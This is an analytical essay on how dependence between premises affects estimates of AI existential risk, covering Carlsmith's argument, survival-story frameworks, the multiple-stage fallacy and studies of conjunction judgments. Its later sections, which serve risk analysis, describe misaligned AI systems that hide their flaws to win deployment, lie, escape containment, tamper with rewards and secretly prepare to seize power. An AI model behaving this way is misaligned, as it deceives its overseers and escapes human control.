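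The chance that all the premises hold can be lower than the independent product even when no two premises are negatively correlated. Suppose you toss two fair coins, and let A be that the first lands heads, B that the second lands heads, and C that they land differently. Any two of these events are independent, but all three can never happen together, even though multiplying their probabilities gives 12.5%. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) gives a formula for the lowest possible probability that n events all happen when every pair is independent. For Carlsmith's six numbers, read as marginal probabilities, the formula gives zero.

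If even two premises exclude each other, the true probability is also zero, however closely the others are connected. Two premises can exclude each other only if their marginal probabilities add up to 100% or less. If Carlsmith's figures are read as marginal probabilities, only premises 3 and 5, at 40% each, meet this condition.

One negative dependence can also outweigh strong positive dependence among the other premises, even if it doesn't make the full set impossible. Suppose premises 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 have the strongest possible positive dependence, so that all five are true 40% of the time instead of the 12.8% that independence implies. Suppose also that when all five are true, people are so alarmed that premise 5, their failure to stop the systems, has only a 4% chance of being true instead of 40%. All six premises are then true 1.6% of the time, and the independent product of 5.1% is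 about three times too high. If a milder reaction left premise 5 with a 20% chance, the true probability would be 8% and the independent product would be too low. The independent product is correct when the reaction reduces premise 5 to about 13%, roughly a third of its marginal probability.

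## Does the direction change when the argument lists ways to survive?

The direction depends on whether humanity needs only one of the listed things or all of them. If any one safeguard would prevent catastrophe, multiplying the probabilities that each fails estimates the probability of catastrophe. Positive dependence between the failures makes that product too low, so assuming independence understates the risk. If humanity avoids catastrophe only when every listed condition holds, multiplying the probabilities of those conditions estimates the probability of survival instead. Positive dependence makes this product too low as well, which overstates the risk.

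### The same dependence, opposite errors

Suppose two safety measures behave like the premises in the example with two world types, each failing 80% of the time if alignment is hard and 20% if it is easy. There is then a 34% chance that both fail and a 34% chance that both work, compared with 25% for each outcome if the measures were independent.

If either measure is enough to save humanity, catastrophe requires both to fail. The risk is then 34%, and assuming independence understates it at 25%. If humanity needs both measures, the risk is 66%, and assuming independence overstates it at 75%.

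The dependence is the same in both cases. If X and Y are 1 when the measures work and 0 when they fail, then Cov(1 − X, 1 − Y) = Cov(X, Y), so failures are exactly as correlated as successes.

The errors are larger with six measures:

| | Risk assuming independence | Risk with two world types |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe only if all six fail | 1.6% | 13.1% |
| Survival only if all six work | 98.4% | 86.9% |

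Both risks move 11.5 percentage points towards 50%. That makes the risk in the top row 8.4 times what independence implies, but lowers the risk in the bottom row by only about an eighth. If the six measures always worked or failed together, the risk would be exactly 50% in both rows, because the outcome of one measure would settle the rest.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) shows the same reversal in engineering by comparing systems that need every part with systems that have backups. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives figures for two steps that each go wrong 5% of the time. With a measured correlation between the steps, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 8.3%, compared with 9.75% if the steps were independent. The chance that both go wrong is 1.67%, compared with 0.25%.

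Carlsmith's argument works like a list of safeguards, because humanity escapes his route to catastrophe if any one premise is false.

### Four survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity might survive AI over the next few thousand years. They describe four ways:

- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
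- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight.** Some systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Any one of these is enough, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Using T, C, A and O for the failures of the four stories in order, the calculation is:

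P(destruction) = P(T) × P(C|T) × P(A|T and C) × P(O|T, C and A)

This is the chain rule, so it doesn't assume independence. Cappelen and colleagues work out the result for several imaginary forecasters. Each percentage below is the chance that a story succeeds if the ones before it have failed.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
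| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They don't adopt any row as their own estimate, but they reject the strong optimist's numbers and think the risk is significant, "say at least 5%".

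They also argue that the challenges to each story are "structurally independent" of those to the others. For instance, a ban is difficult because countries and companies are racing, while oversight is difficult because it relies on fallible people and equipment. If the challenges really were unrelated, a forecaster could judge each story almost separately.

But Cappelen and colleagues concede that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. If AI systems and people conflict over resources or control, the systems are more likely to have dangerous goals and are also harder to control. A forecaster who judged oversight without assuming that alignment had failed would therefore be too optimistic about oversight. If the moderate optimist made this mistake throughout, the four 50% figures would be marginal probabilities. If the failures also depended on the two world types above, the risk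 would be 20.6%, more than three times the 6.25% in the table.

One of their own examples shows dependence in the other direction. In 2030, safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody imposes the ban on further development that its destruction might have prompted, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If this pattern is common, a ban is more likely in futures where other safeguards fail, so multiplying the probabilities as if they were independent overstates the risk.

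### Whether the safeguards really are separate

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, accepts the formula but argues that the stories are too closely connected for the moderate optimist's 50% figures to be reasonable. People will probably use AI to control AI, which only works if the controlling AI is aligned. Grossi splits oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, and treats them as equally likely. If alignment fails, only the methods that don't need it remain, so the chance that oversight works falls from 50% to 25%. The risk becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 9.4%. This is 50% higher than the moderate optimist's 6.25%, though Grossi calls it roughly a 33% increase. Adding a third kind of oversight, which depends on a ban, brings the risk to 10.4%.

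This adjustment corrects for under-conditioning, so a forecaster who had already imagined a world without aligned AI before choosing 50% would have no reason to lower it. Its direction is more convincing than its size, because Grossi's figures don't quite fit together. He assumes that aligned AI would always make oversight work, so if alignment has a 50% chance, oversight through aligned AI must have at least a 50% chance by itself, not the 25% he gives it.

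Grossi describes another connection, in which an attempted ban cuts off research funding but doesn't hold. Someone builds extremely powerful AI anyway, mostly by having AI improve itself, and the methods for controlling it are out of date. The failed ban has made oversight less likely to work. The size of this effect depends on how often people try to impose a ban and fail, since the formula's condition that no ban holds also covers futures in which nobody tries.

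Safeguards of the same kind can also share weaknesses. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion; if they are perfectly correlated, it is one time in ten. Dung and Mai compare seven real or proposed alignment techniques and judge six of them vulnerable to a system generalizing from its training in dangerous ways. The techniques that are cheapest to adopt share almost all of the weaknesses the paper considers. The analysis, which Dung and Mai call exploratory, doesn't provide a correlation to use in a formula, but it makes the one-in-ten-billion figure hard to take seriously. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise warns against inferring independence from the number of checks.

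### Survival stories that nobody listed

The formula gives the right answer only if the four stories cover every way to survive. Leonard Dung's commentary in *Philosophy of AI*, *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, doubts that they do. Many superhuman AI systems might coexist, some misaligned and beyond human control, and keep one another from taking over. Similarly, no human has destroyed humanity, partly because no one person is powerful enough and large groups find it hard to coordinate.

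Adding a fifth story called "anything else" makes the list complete, but Dung argues that nobody can estimate its probability without some idea of what it contains. He concludes that listing survival stories gives an upper bound on the risk. Arguments like Carlsmith's give a lower bound, because they can miss routes to catastrophe. If someone's lower bound is above their upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong.

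In a December 2025 reply to their critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept the point in principle and are willing to add a story with many competing AI systems, but they doubt the overestimate is large. They compare their method to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party by listing the likely reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The list may be incomplete, but if the friend stays away, it will probably be for one of the listed reasons.

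Grossi shows how much missing stories could matter. A fifth story with a 50% chance halves the moderate optimist's risk to 3.1%. If "anything else" contains four such stories, making eight in all, the risk falls to 0.39%. In that calculation, however, each new story has a 50% chance even after all the others have failed. If the 50% figures are instead marginal and the chance of each of the eight stories depends on which of the two world types we are in, the risk is 8.4%. That is well below the 20.6% for four stories, but the extra stories reduce the risk by a much smaller factor because they tend to fail in the same futures as the original four.

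Dung's estimate is an upper bound only if the conditional probabilities are right. Leaving out a survival story makes the estimate too high, but overlooking positive dependence makes it too low.

Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, questions whether one success is enough for humanity to survive. AI might gradually weaken many connected institutions until a shock brings them down together, much as banks became fragile before the financial crisis. A technical plateau wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because AI systems already deployed could do the damage. Cappelen and colleagues answer that such a case wouldn't count as a technical plateau, since the systems were powerful enough to destroy humanity over a long period. This reply defends their definition of a plateau but makes a plateau harder to reach.

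If humanity needs several safeguards to work, but not all of them, dependence may not affect the risk. Suppose it needs any two out of three, and each has a 50% chance of working. The risk is 50% whether the safeguards are independent or follow the two world types.

### When many things must go right

Nate Soares's *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) lists conditions for survival. Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, above 90%. His argument is "disjunctive" because any one of several failures is enough for disaster, whereas Carlsmith's is "conjunctive" because disaster requires all of its premises to be true.

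Soares divides the conditions into three groups:

- **The state of the world.** A leading organization needs a workable plan for using AGI to prevent disaster, and enough time to carry it out. Governments must not get in the way.
- **Technical work.** Researchers need to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study.
- **The organization itself.** It needs to tell real alignment solutions from fake ones under great pressure, heed warning signs and avoid leaking the technology.

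He doesn't give these conditions separate probabilities or multiply them. He raises the objection that a long list of requirements makes survival look too unlikely if the requirements are correlated. He agrees that they are correlated and that the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. If humanity can solve one of the problems, it can probably solve others, so adding items to the list can't push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

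Suppose survival requires meeting ten conditions, and there is a 10% chance that humanity handles AI competently. If it does, each condition has a 99% chance of being met; if not, each has a 30% chance. Each condition's overall chance is then about 37%, so assuming independence gives a 0.005% chance of survival. The true chance is 9%, almost all of it from the competent futures. If competence raised each condition's chance only to 80%, the chance of survival would be about 1%, and longer lists would keep lowering it. Soares's floor therefore holds only if a competent humanity would be almost certain to meet every condition.

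Even the corrected figure leaves a 91% risk. Soares holds roughly this position. He accepts positive dependence but thinks humanity is probably incompetent, citing the US government's early response to COVID-19 as evidence. Someone who disagrees with him should therefore argue about competence, since he already allows for correlation.

Soares's list may also leave out ways to survive. The commenter titotal objected that Soares assumes an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. If such an AI might fail, humanity could survive without meeting the conditions. Soares notes that some conditions trade off against one another, so a good enough technical solution might make up for poor coordination. Both points make survival more likely than the full list suggests.

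Believing in positive dependence therefore brings the two camps' estimates closer together. People who multiply the chances of things going wrong should raise their estimate of the risk, and people who multiply the chances of things going right should lower theirs, because good outcomes tend to occur together and so do bad ones. This makes complete failure and complete success both more likely than independence implies.

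### Choosing between the two framings

Rewording an argument can't change the risk if the conditional probabilities stay consistent. For two safeguards, with F for failure and S for success:

P(F₁) × P(F₂|F₁) = 1 − [P(S₁) + P(F₁) × P(S₂|F₁)]

The left side multiplies the failures, and the right side subtracts every way of surviving from 1. The two sides are equal because P(S₂|F₁) = 1 − P(F₂|F₁). With Carlsmith's numbers, 350 out of 1,000 futures avoid catastrophe at premise 1, and 130, 312, 73, 81 and 3 avoid it at premises 2 through 6. That totals 949 and leaves the same 51 catastrophes.

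However, Carlsmith's and Soares's arguments differ in substance, not just wording. Six yes-or-no questions have 64 possible combinations of answers. Only one combination ends in catastrophe if any single success is enough, but 63 do if humanity needs all six. Forecasters could therefore agree on the probability of every combination and still disagree widely about the risk. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* points out that both structures are simplifications, since a disaster might happen if two conditions hold together or if a third holds alone.

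A team that turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive computer model discussed this choice in 2023. They thought requiring a complete, stable solution might be too demanding, because humanity has survived earlier dangers without one. A list of survival conditions leaves little room for partial or temporary solutions. But if many groups can build AGI and any one of them could cause a catastrophe, treating disaster as the default makes more sense. The team linked Soares's preference for that framing to his views that alignment is extremely hard, that AI will advance quickly and that countermeasures are unlikely to work.

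They recommended staying uncertain about which framing is right and comparing a detailed model of each kind. But averaging the two models' answers would not correct for dependence, because each model still needs properly conditional probabilities.

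## Why might the premises be true or false together?

The premises of an AI risk argument could be positively dependent for causal reasons, because some conditions in the world, such as alignment being difficult, would help make several of them true. They could also be dependent for a separate, evidential reason. If the early premises come true, the view of the world that predicted them becomes more credible, and so do its predictions about the later ones.

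### Conditions that help several premises along

If alignment is hard, premises 3, 4 and 5 are all more likely to be true. For example, developers may be unable to tell whether a system has the goals they intended or only behaves well during tests. A misaligned system could then look attractive to deploy, seek power in situations the tests didn't cover, and appear fixed after a failure when it isn't.

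Competition likewise makes premises 2 to 5 more likely to be true. If a company releases a system it has doubts about because it fears losing customers, the same fear gives it a reason not to withdraw the system after it does damage.

Fast growth in AI capabilities would make it more likely that people can build APS systems by 2070 (premise 1). It would also leave them less time to learn to align these systems (premise 3), and less time between the first serious failures and the arrival of systems too powerful to stop (premise 5).

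These conditions create dependence only because forecasters are unsure whether they hold. A forecaster who knew exactly how hard alignment was would already have accounted for that in every probability, and would learn nothing about it from premise 3 coming true. The causal argument should therefore matter less to people already confident that alignment is hard or that it is easy.

### When a rival view gains credit

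Two premises can be dependent even if no condition in the world affects both. Suppose someone doubts both that APS systems will be possible by 2070 and that aligned ones will be hard to build, because they think AI researchers exaggerate. If a company builds an APS system in 2035, this person has less reason to dismiss the researchers' warnings about alignment, even if the early date doesn't make alignment any harder.

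This effect can be large even for a skeptic. Imagine that a skeptic's own view gives each of six premises a 30% chance, while a rival's view gives each a 90% chance, and that the premises are independent on either view. The skeptic thinks there is a 10% chance that the rival's view is the right one. Each premise then has a marginal probability of 36%, and multiplying six of these gives 0.2%. The correct figure is:

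10% × 0.9⁶ + 90% × 0.3⁶ = 5.4%

That is about 25 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the one-in-ten chance that the rival is right. Learning that two premises are true would raise that chance to 50%, and learning that five are true would raise it to 96%. However, if the skeptic initially gives the rival's view only a 1% chance, the correct figure is 0.6%. So the answer depends mostly on how likely the skeptic thinks the rival's view is, and the evidential argument doesn't by itself make catastrophe likely.

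Shared errors cause the same problem when people combine evidence about AI systems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that writes ten research papers, each with evidence that the agent's successor isn't scheming (secretly working against its developers). If the papers were independent evidence, scheming would look very unlikely, but all ten could be wrong for the same reason if the human reviewers share a bias.

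### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that people who multiply the probabilities of many steps tend to get answers that are far too low. His main example was Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the nomination. Arbital lists Silver's six stages: "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". At 50% each, they multiply to 1.6%, roughly the 2% Silver gave.

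The total probability can be much higher even if each stage has a 50% chance. Suppose a forecaster in August 2015 assumed that Trump had the same chance of passing every stage, but had no idea how strong a candidate he was and thought this chance was equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Each stage would then have a marginal probability of 50%, as in Silver's estimate. But each success would be evidence of strength, so the probability of passing a stage, given success in all the earlier ones, would rise from 50% to 67%, 75%, 80%, 83% and 86%. (After n successes in a row, the probability of another is (n + 1)/(n + 2).) The product of these six probabilities is one in seven, or 14%.

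After four successes, this forecaster would give Trump a 71% chance of passing the last two stages, close to the 75% in the prediction markets. The match is partly luck, but the example shows that a forecaster could keep Silver's 50% as the marginal probability of passing each stage and still give Trump a much better chance overall.

Silver's later explanation fits the evidential argument. In *How Trump conquered the Republican Party* (2026), he calls the forecast "the biggest mistake of my career" and traces it to a lesson he drew from the 2012 campaign, when insurgent candidates such as Herman Cain and Newt Gingrich rose in the polls and then faded under scrutiny. That one lesson gave him a reason to doubt Trump at several stages, so when Trump survived the scrutiny, Silver had less reason to doubt him at the remaining stages. The Princeton Election Consortium's *Thoughts on Faulty Priors*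 instead blames the theory that party insiders effectively choose the nominee. Analysts committed to that theory found it hard to accept polls that pointed to Trump.

Silver did revise his numbers as the campaign went on. Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) quotes his list of the chances he and his colleagues gave Trump: 2% in August, 5% in September, 6% in November, about 7% in early December and 12% to 13% in early January. No state had voted by then, so Trump had passed at most two stages. Even if he had passed two, a 50% chance at each of the other four would have given him only about a 6% chance overall. Silver's January figure implies nearly 60% for each. This is what we would expect if his August numbers weren't properly conditioned on Trump passing the earlier stages, but it doesn't prove that they weren't, because Silver had also seen months of polls by January.

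Only one of the three parts of Yudkowsky's criticism concerns dependence between the stages. He argues that people update too little when they imagine the earlier stages coming true.

People also overlook other routes to the same outcome. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates beforehand to avoid one. This problem is probably limited in Carlsmith's argument. He told a critic in 2021 that almost any catastrophe of the kind he had in mind would involve premises 4 to 6, so the main premises it could happen without were 2 and 3. He doubted that routes without them made up more than half of the risk. If those routes made up half, his estimate would rise from 5% to 10%.

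People also prefer middling probabilities. Suppose a claim is 90% likely to be true and is divided into 24 steps that must all hold. If the steps are equally likely, each needs a conditional probability of about 99.6%. Someone who finds that overconfident and assigns each step 95% will get 29% for the whole claim. This error would occur even if the steps were independent, and someone who wants a claim to look unlikely can increase the error by adding steps.

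The word "fallacy" is misleading because the chain rule of probability is valid, so a wrong answer must come from wrong inputs. Commenters on a copy of Yudkowsky's post made this objection, and one who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters used the method all the time. There is also little evidence that multiplying probabilities in this way usually gives too low an answer, and some people who believe it does admit that they haven't seen good evidence from actual forecasts.

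### Why people might update too little

One explanation is that forecasters base many of their probability estimates on a few rules of thumb. For example, someone who thinks progress usually comes in sudden jumps will find it more likely that safety methods fail without warning (premise 3) and that a misaligned system gains power before anyone can react (premise 5). Someone who thinks society usually gives in to strong incentives will assign high probabilities to premises 2 and 4. The estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers tend to rise and fall together in roughly this way.

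When skeptics suppose that premise 3 is true, they change their minds about alignment, but they may not question the rule of thumb that made them doubt it. They then use the same rule to judge premise 5. Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work, which Yudkowsky also criticized, may have had this problem. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, and Kaufman listed about 30 things that could go wrong. His numbers implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. A commenter pointed out that if they did go well, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make many of the later failures less likely. Other commenters thought Yudkowsky's criticism of Kaufman was unfair because he hadn't shown where the errors were.

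A second explanation is that people usually estimate the probabilities of AI premises because somebody else has argued for them. If the early premises come true, skeptics should move towards the view of whoever predicted them, even if they don't understand how that person reached the predictions. This is hard to do when only imagining that the predictions were right, because skeptics can't easily think as that person does, so they return to their own reasoning for the next premise.

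When a premise turns out to be true, that supports every view that predicted it, whether the view holds that the later premises are true or that one of them is false. For example, if alignment turns out to be hard, that also supports people who expected it to be hard but thought governments would shut down dangerous systems in time. How far skeptics should raise the probability of premise 5 therefore depends on how plausible each of these views was beforehand.

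A mathematical result describes how an ideal reasoner would learn to trust a source. A logical inductor is an idealized program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them so that no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money from it while risking only a limited amount. Suppose a fast procedure produces an endless list of statements that are consistent with one another and with the program's axioms. As the list grows and the program has more time to compute, the probability it gives the next statement, assuming all the earlier ones are true, approaches 100%. This happens even if no statement on the list follows from the others and each one seems unlikely by itself.

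A long enough run of correct predictions can justify trusting their source without knowing how it works. The result doesn't establish how long the run must be, and six premises may be far too few. It also concerns an ideal reasoner, so it can't show that people update too little. It supports optimists as much as pessimists, because the reasoner would also come to trust a list of reassuring statements if we asked it to suppose that the earlier ones were true.

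### Experiments on supposing and learning

If people update less on something they imagine than on something they see, step-by-step estimates will tend to understate positive dependence. *Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people do update less, using questions about the 1992 US presidential election. One group of students saw whether Bill Clinton had won or lost a swing state, then estimated the probability that he had the same result in another. A second group only supposed the result in the first state before estimating the second. A third estimated the second state's result without any information about the first.

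| Group (20 students each) | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Saw the first result | 64% |
| Supposed the first result | 53% |
| Had no first result | 51% |

The two states had the same result 60% of the time. The estimates of students who saw the first result were therefore slightly too high on average, while the estimates of those who only supposed it barely moved from the 51% that people gave without it. If a forecaster in the earlier six-premise example made an equally small share of the correct adjustment to each probability, the product would be 2.7% instead of 13.1%.

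Zhao and colleagues found a different pattern in two experiments with decks of cards. Students who supposed part of what was on a card made larger errors than students who saw that part. But the two groups' average answers were almost the same, so supposing doesn't always push estimates in one direction.

*Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2024) reports a larger experiment with 450 people. Participants knew the mix of blue and orange balls in two bags, and estimated which bag a ball had come from. Some saw the ball's color before estimating, while others had to suppose it was blue or orange. On the scale introduced earlier, where 1 is correct and 0 means ignoring the evidence, those who saw the color scored 0.76 and those who supposed it scored 0.63.

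In the six-premise example, these scores would give products of 11.6% and 10.4%, so supposing instead of seeing would lower the estimate by only about one percentage point. The election experiment suggests a much larger effect. A likely reason is that its students had to work out for themselves what one state's result implied about another's, while Aina and colleagues told people what was in the bags. AI forecasters also have to work out what one premise implies about another, so their errors may be closer to those in the election experiment, although its groups of 20 were too small to measure the effect precisely.

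Aina and colleagues also asked a third group to consider both colors side by side. This removed the extra error only when the two colors were equally informative. Forecasters might therefore do better if they also imagined each premise being false, though learning that an AI premise is true will seldom be exactly as informative as learning that it is false. Of 38 economists surveyed beforehand, only one expected people to be less accurate when they considered both possible colors than when they saw the ball.

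### When people judge the whole chain at once

Carlsmith accepts that forecasters may update too little on earlier premises, but he points out that using fewer premises can hide how many things must be true for the conclusion to hold. Psychologists have found good evidence of this problem. In Maya Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), people chose between betting on a single event and betting on a series of events. Their choices implied that they overestimated the chance of a whole series happening. They also underestimated the chance of at least one of several events happening, which is the kind of judgment Soares's argument requires.

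Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, had 29 students watch draws from five boxes of marbles and then estimate the chances of various results. On average, the students overestimated the chance of a particular result from a single draw by 3 to 4 percentage points, and the chance of two draws both giving a particular result by 17 to 18 points. About half of the estimates for two draws were higher than the same student's estimate for one of the draws alone, which breaks a basic rule of probability. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* counts this error, the conjunction fallacy, among the most reliable findings about human judgment.

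Many of the students seemed to average the two probabilities instead of multiplying them, with more weight on the lower one. If the lower one gets 80% of the weight, chances of 50% and 80% combine to 56% instead of the correct 40%. Watching more draws didn't reduce the overestimation, but in a second experiment, giving people the separate probabilities as a memory aid did. This is one reason to write down the steps of an argument.

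Forecasters have reported a similar benefit. One who defended Carlsmith's method said that people tend to jump from an event such as a clash between two countries to a high estimate of the chance of war, and that going through the steps in between usually lowers the estimate.

But these experiments don't show that direct estimates of AI risk are too high, because Nilsson and colleagues used independent draws, for which the simple product is correct. If premises are positively dependent, the correct probability is higher than the product. van Gelder (2016), in *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, suggests that Yudkowsky's point may help explain why people fail to multiply. If the chains of events people meet in ordinary life are mostly positively dependent, estimates above the product would often be sensible. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*,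 compared repeated and one-off events, with and without causal links, and concluded that people use different strategies to judge conjunctions. Results for marbles may therefore not apply to AI premises, which are one-off and causally linked.

People may update too little and overestimate conjunctions for the same reason. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) argues that random noise in people's judgments can produce both errors. When the true probability is close to 0% or 100%, there is more room to err towards the middle than away from it, so noisy estimates are, on average, too close to 50%. But Nilsson and colleagues found that students who gave less consistent answers were no more likely to commit the conjunction fallacy, which is evidence against this explanation.

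A tendency to give estimates too close to 50% affects multiplying the premises differently from judging the catastrophe directly. Suppose Carlsmith's six numbers are exactly right, and a forecaster moves every estimate a tenth of the way towards 50%. Multiplying the six adjusted numbers gives 4.7% instead of 5.1%, because the two premises at 40% go up while the other four go down. If the forecaster judges the catastrophe directly, the same adjustment raises the estimate from 5.1% to 9.6%. With six premises at 90% each, the adjustment lowers the product from 53% to 40% but hardly changes the direct estimate. The tendency therefore distorts step-by-step estimates most when every premise is very likely, which is not the case in Carlsmith's argument.

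## Why might one premise make the next less likely?

Problems with AI can also make later premises less likely because people respond to them, for example by holding back systems that misbehave in tests or restricting ones that do serious harm.

A response creates negative dependence only if people are more likely to make it when the earlier premise is true. Suppose governments were 50% likely to ban APS systems, however hard alignment turned out to be. That would make premise 4 less likely, but it wouldn't make premises 3 and 4 negatively dependent.

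### Systems too unreliable to deploy

Poor alignment can make a system less useful and so harder to sell, as with Carlsmith's house-cleaning robots. GPT-3, an early language model, seemed to contain a lot of basic medical knowledge, but users had trouble getting at it, partly because OpenAI had trained the model to predict text rather than help people. Failures are also expensive for developers. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company about $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

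A system that ignores instructions or tampers with its reward signal during testing is unlikely to reach customers. In an argument with the premises "alignment is hard" and "people deploy the systems anyway", this makes the second premise less likely given the first, which is negative dependence. In Carlsmith's argument, such failures mostly affect premise 3, which requires the misaligned systems to look attractive to deploy. If every misaligned system is obviously useless, premise 3 is false. A forecaster who assumes premise 3 has already excluded the obviously useless systems, so lowering the probability of premise 4 because of them would count them twice.

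The remaining misaligned systems are ones that people want to use. Carlsmith compares them to genetically engineered chimpanzees, smarter than humans, that will design vaccines or win elections for anyone who offers the right rewards, but will seize power if they get a good chance. During a pandemic, some people would use the chimpanzees despite knowing the danger.

### Early warnings

Premise 3 can also make premise 4 less likely through warning shots. Carlsmith's examples include weaker systems lying to humans, breaking out of contained environments, getting unauthorized access to resources and manipulating rewards. Researchers might then put more effort into alignment, and companies might hold systems back. Earlier warnings help more because the systems are easier to control and people have longer to respond.

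Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in a 2020 interview that if progress is gradual and misalignment is a real problem, he would expect people to notice it well before it became catastrophic. He thought they presumably wouldn't "plough ahead creating systems that keep failing in this horrible, confusing way".

Warnings might also come from misaligned systems that overestimate their own abilities. Imagine 100 systems secretly preparing to seize power. Each needs ten years of preparation to succeed, but their estimates of the time needed average ten years with a standard deviation of two. If their errors are independent, the lowest estimate will be about five years. The system that made it will act first, probably fail, and alert people while the others are still preparing. With only ten systems, the lowest estimate averages about seven years, and with three, just over eight.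 The more widespread misalignment is, the sooner people are likely to see a failed attempt.

This depends on the systems making different mistakes. If many of them are copies of a few models, they will tend to misjudge in the same direction. With a correlation of 0.75 between their errors, the lowest of 100 estimates averages 7.5 years instead of 5. Capabilities might also improve so quickly that a newer system is ready before an older one acts too soon. A clumsy enough first attempt could also reassure people instead of frightening them.

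### Recalls, laws and treaties

Failures after deployment could make premise 5 less likely. Carlsmith thinks people might contain a series of increasingly serious failures, such as systems stealing money or taking over infrastructure. In response, companies might recall products, legislatures might pass laws, and countries might sign treaties. A frightening enough failure might lead to worldwide bans that would have seemed impossible before. There is some precedent for restraint, since people have avoided cloning humans, and nuclear weapons have spread less than Carlsmith thinks he would have predicted in 1950.

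Premise 4 can have this effect only if the damage comes before the takeover and people know what caused it. Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold is a total across all systems, so many smaller losses that nobody connects could meet it. The damage could also happen during the takeover itself, too late for a new law to help. Or systems might gain power quietly, through legitimate business and persuasion, and do little visible harm until people can no longer remove them.

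### Sleepwalk bias

Forecasters may tend to leave out such responses. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), Stefan Schubert uses "sleepwalk bias" for the tendency to underestimate how much others will do to avoid a disaster. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a revolution, forecasts of resource shortages, and fears about the Y2K computer bug.

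He suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will try to change it. People also confuse predictions with warnings, which describe what will happen if nobody acts.

A warning describes what could happen if nobody responds strongly, so using it as a prediction adds that condition to the probability. Suppose that if premises 1 to 4 are true, there is a 50% chance of a strong response. Suppose also that premise 5 has a 20% chance of being true with that response and a 60% chance without it. Its probability given premises 1 to 4 is then 40%. A forecaster who uses 60% has also assumed that nobody responds strongly, which makes the final product 1.5 times as high as it should be.

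The evidence that forecasters generally make this mistake is thin. Schubert gave examples of disasters that people averted, and a commenter replied with some that people failed to avert, including the First World War and the 2008 financial crisis. Another commenter noted that a proper test would need a representative sample of predictions, which is hard to collect. Schubert claimed only that the bias is one reason to worry somewhat less, and that other reasons might outweigh it. He also thought people who study existential risk might have overcome the bias or even overcorrected for it.

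Schubert later listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

- The disaster arrives too fast for people to react.
- It is hard to observe, or people can't tell whether it will happen.
- It isn't prominent enough to compete with more immediate concerns.
- Conflict or free-riding gets in the way of cooperation.
- The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

All of these could apply to AI, and the last is close to premise 3. So the difficulty that prompts people to respond could also make their response less likely to succeed. Schubert suspects that forecasters don't distinguish enough between cases where these conditions hold and cases where they don't. If he is right, they overestimate sleepwalking in general but might underestimate it for AI.

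### When the danger is hidden

People can respond to a danger only if they notice it. Suppose there is a 40% chance that alignment is hard. People deploy APS systems 80% of the time if alignment is easy, 30% of the time if it is hard and they can see that, and 90% of the time if it is hard but they can't see that.

Deployment can be more likely when the difficulty of alignment is hidden than when alignment is easy. As Carlsmith explains, a misaligned system with long-term goals may try to get deployed, because deployment would give it more influence. It would then have a reason to perform well in tests and to persuade people that it shares their goals. An aligned system might be more open about its flaws.

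The table shows the probability that alignment is hard and people deploy the systems, depending on how often the difficulty is visible.

| Share of hard cases that are visible | Chance of deployment if alignment is hard | True probability of both | Independent product |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30% | 12% | 24% |
| Half | 60% | 24% | 28.8% |
| One sixth | 80% | 32% | 32% |
| One tenth | 84% | 33.6% | 32.6% |
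| None | 90% | 36% | 33.6% |

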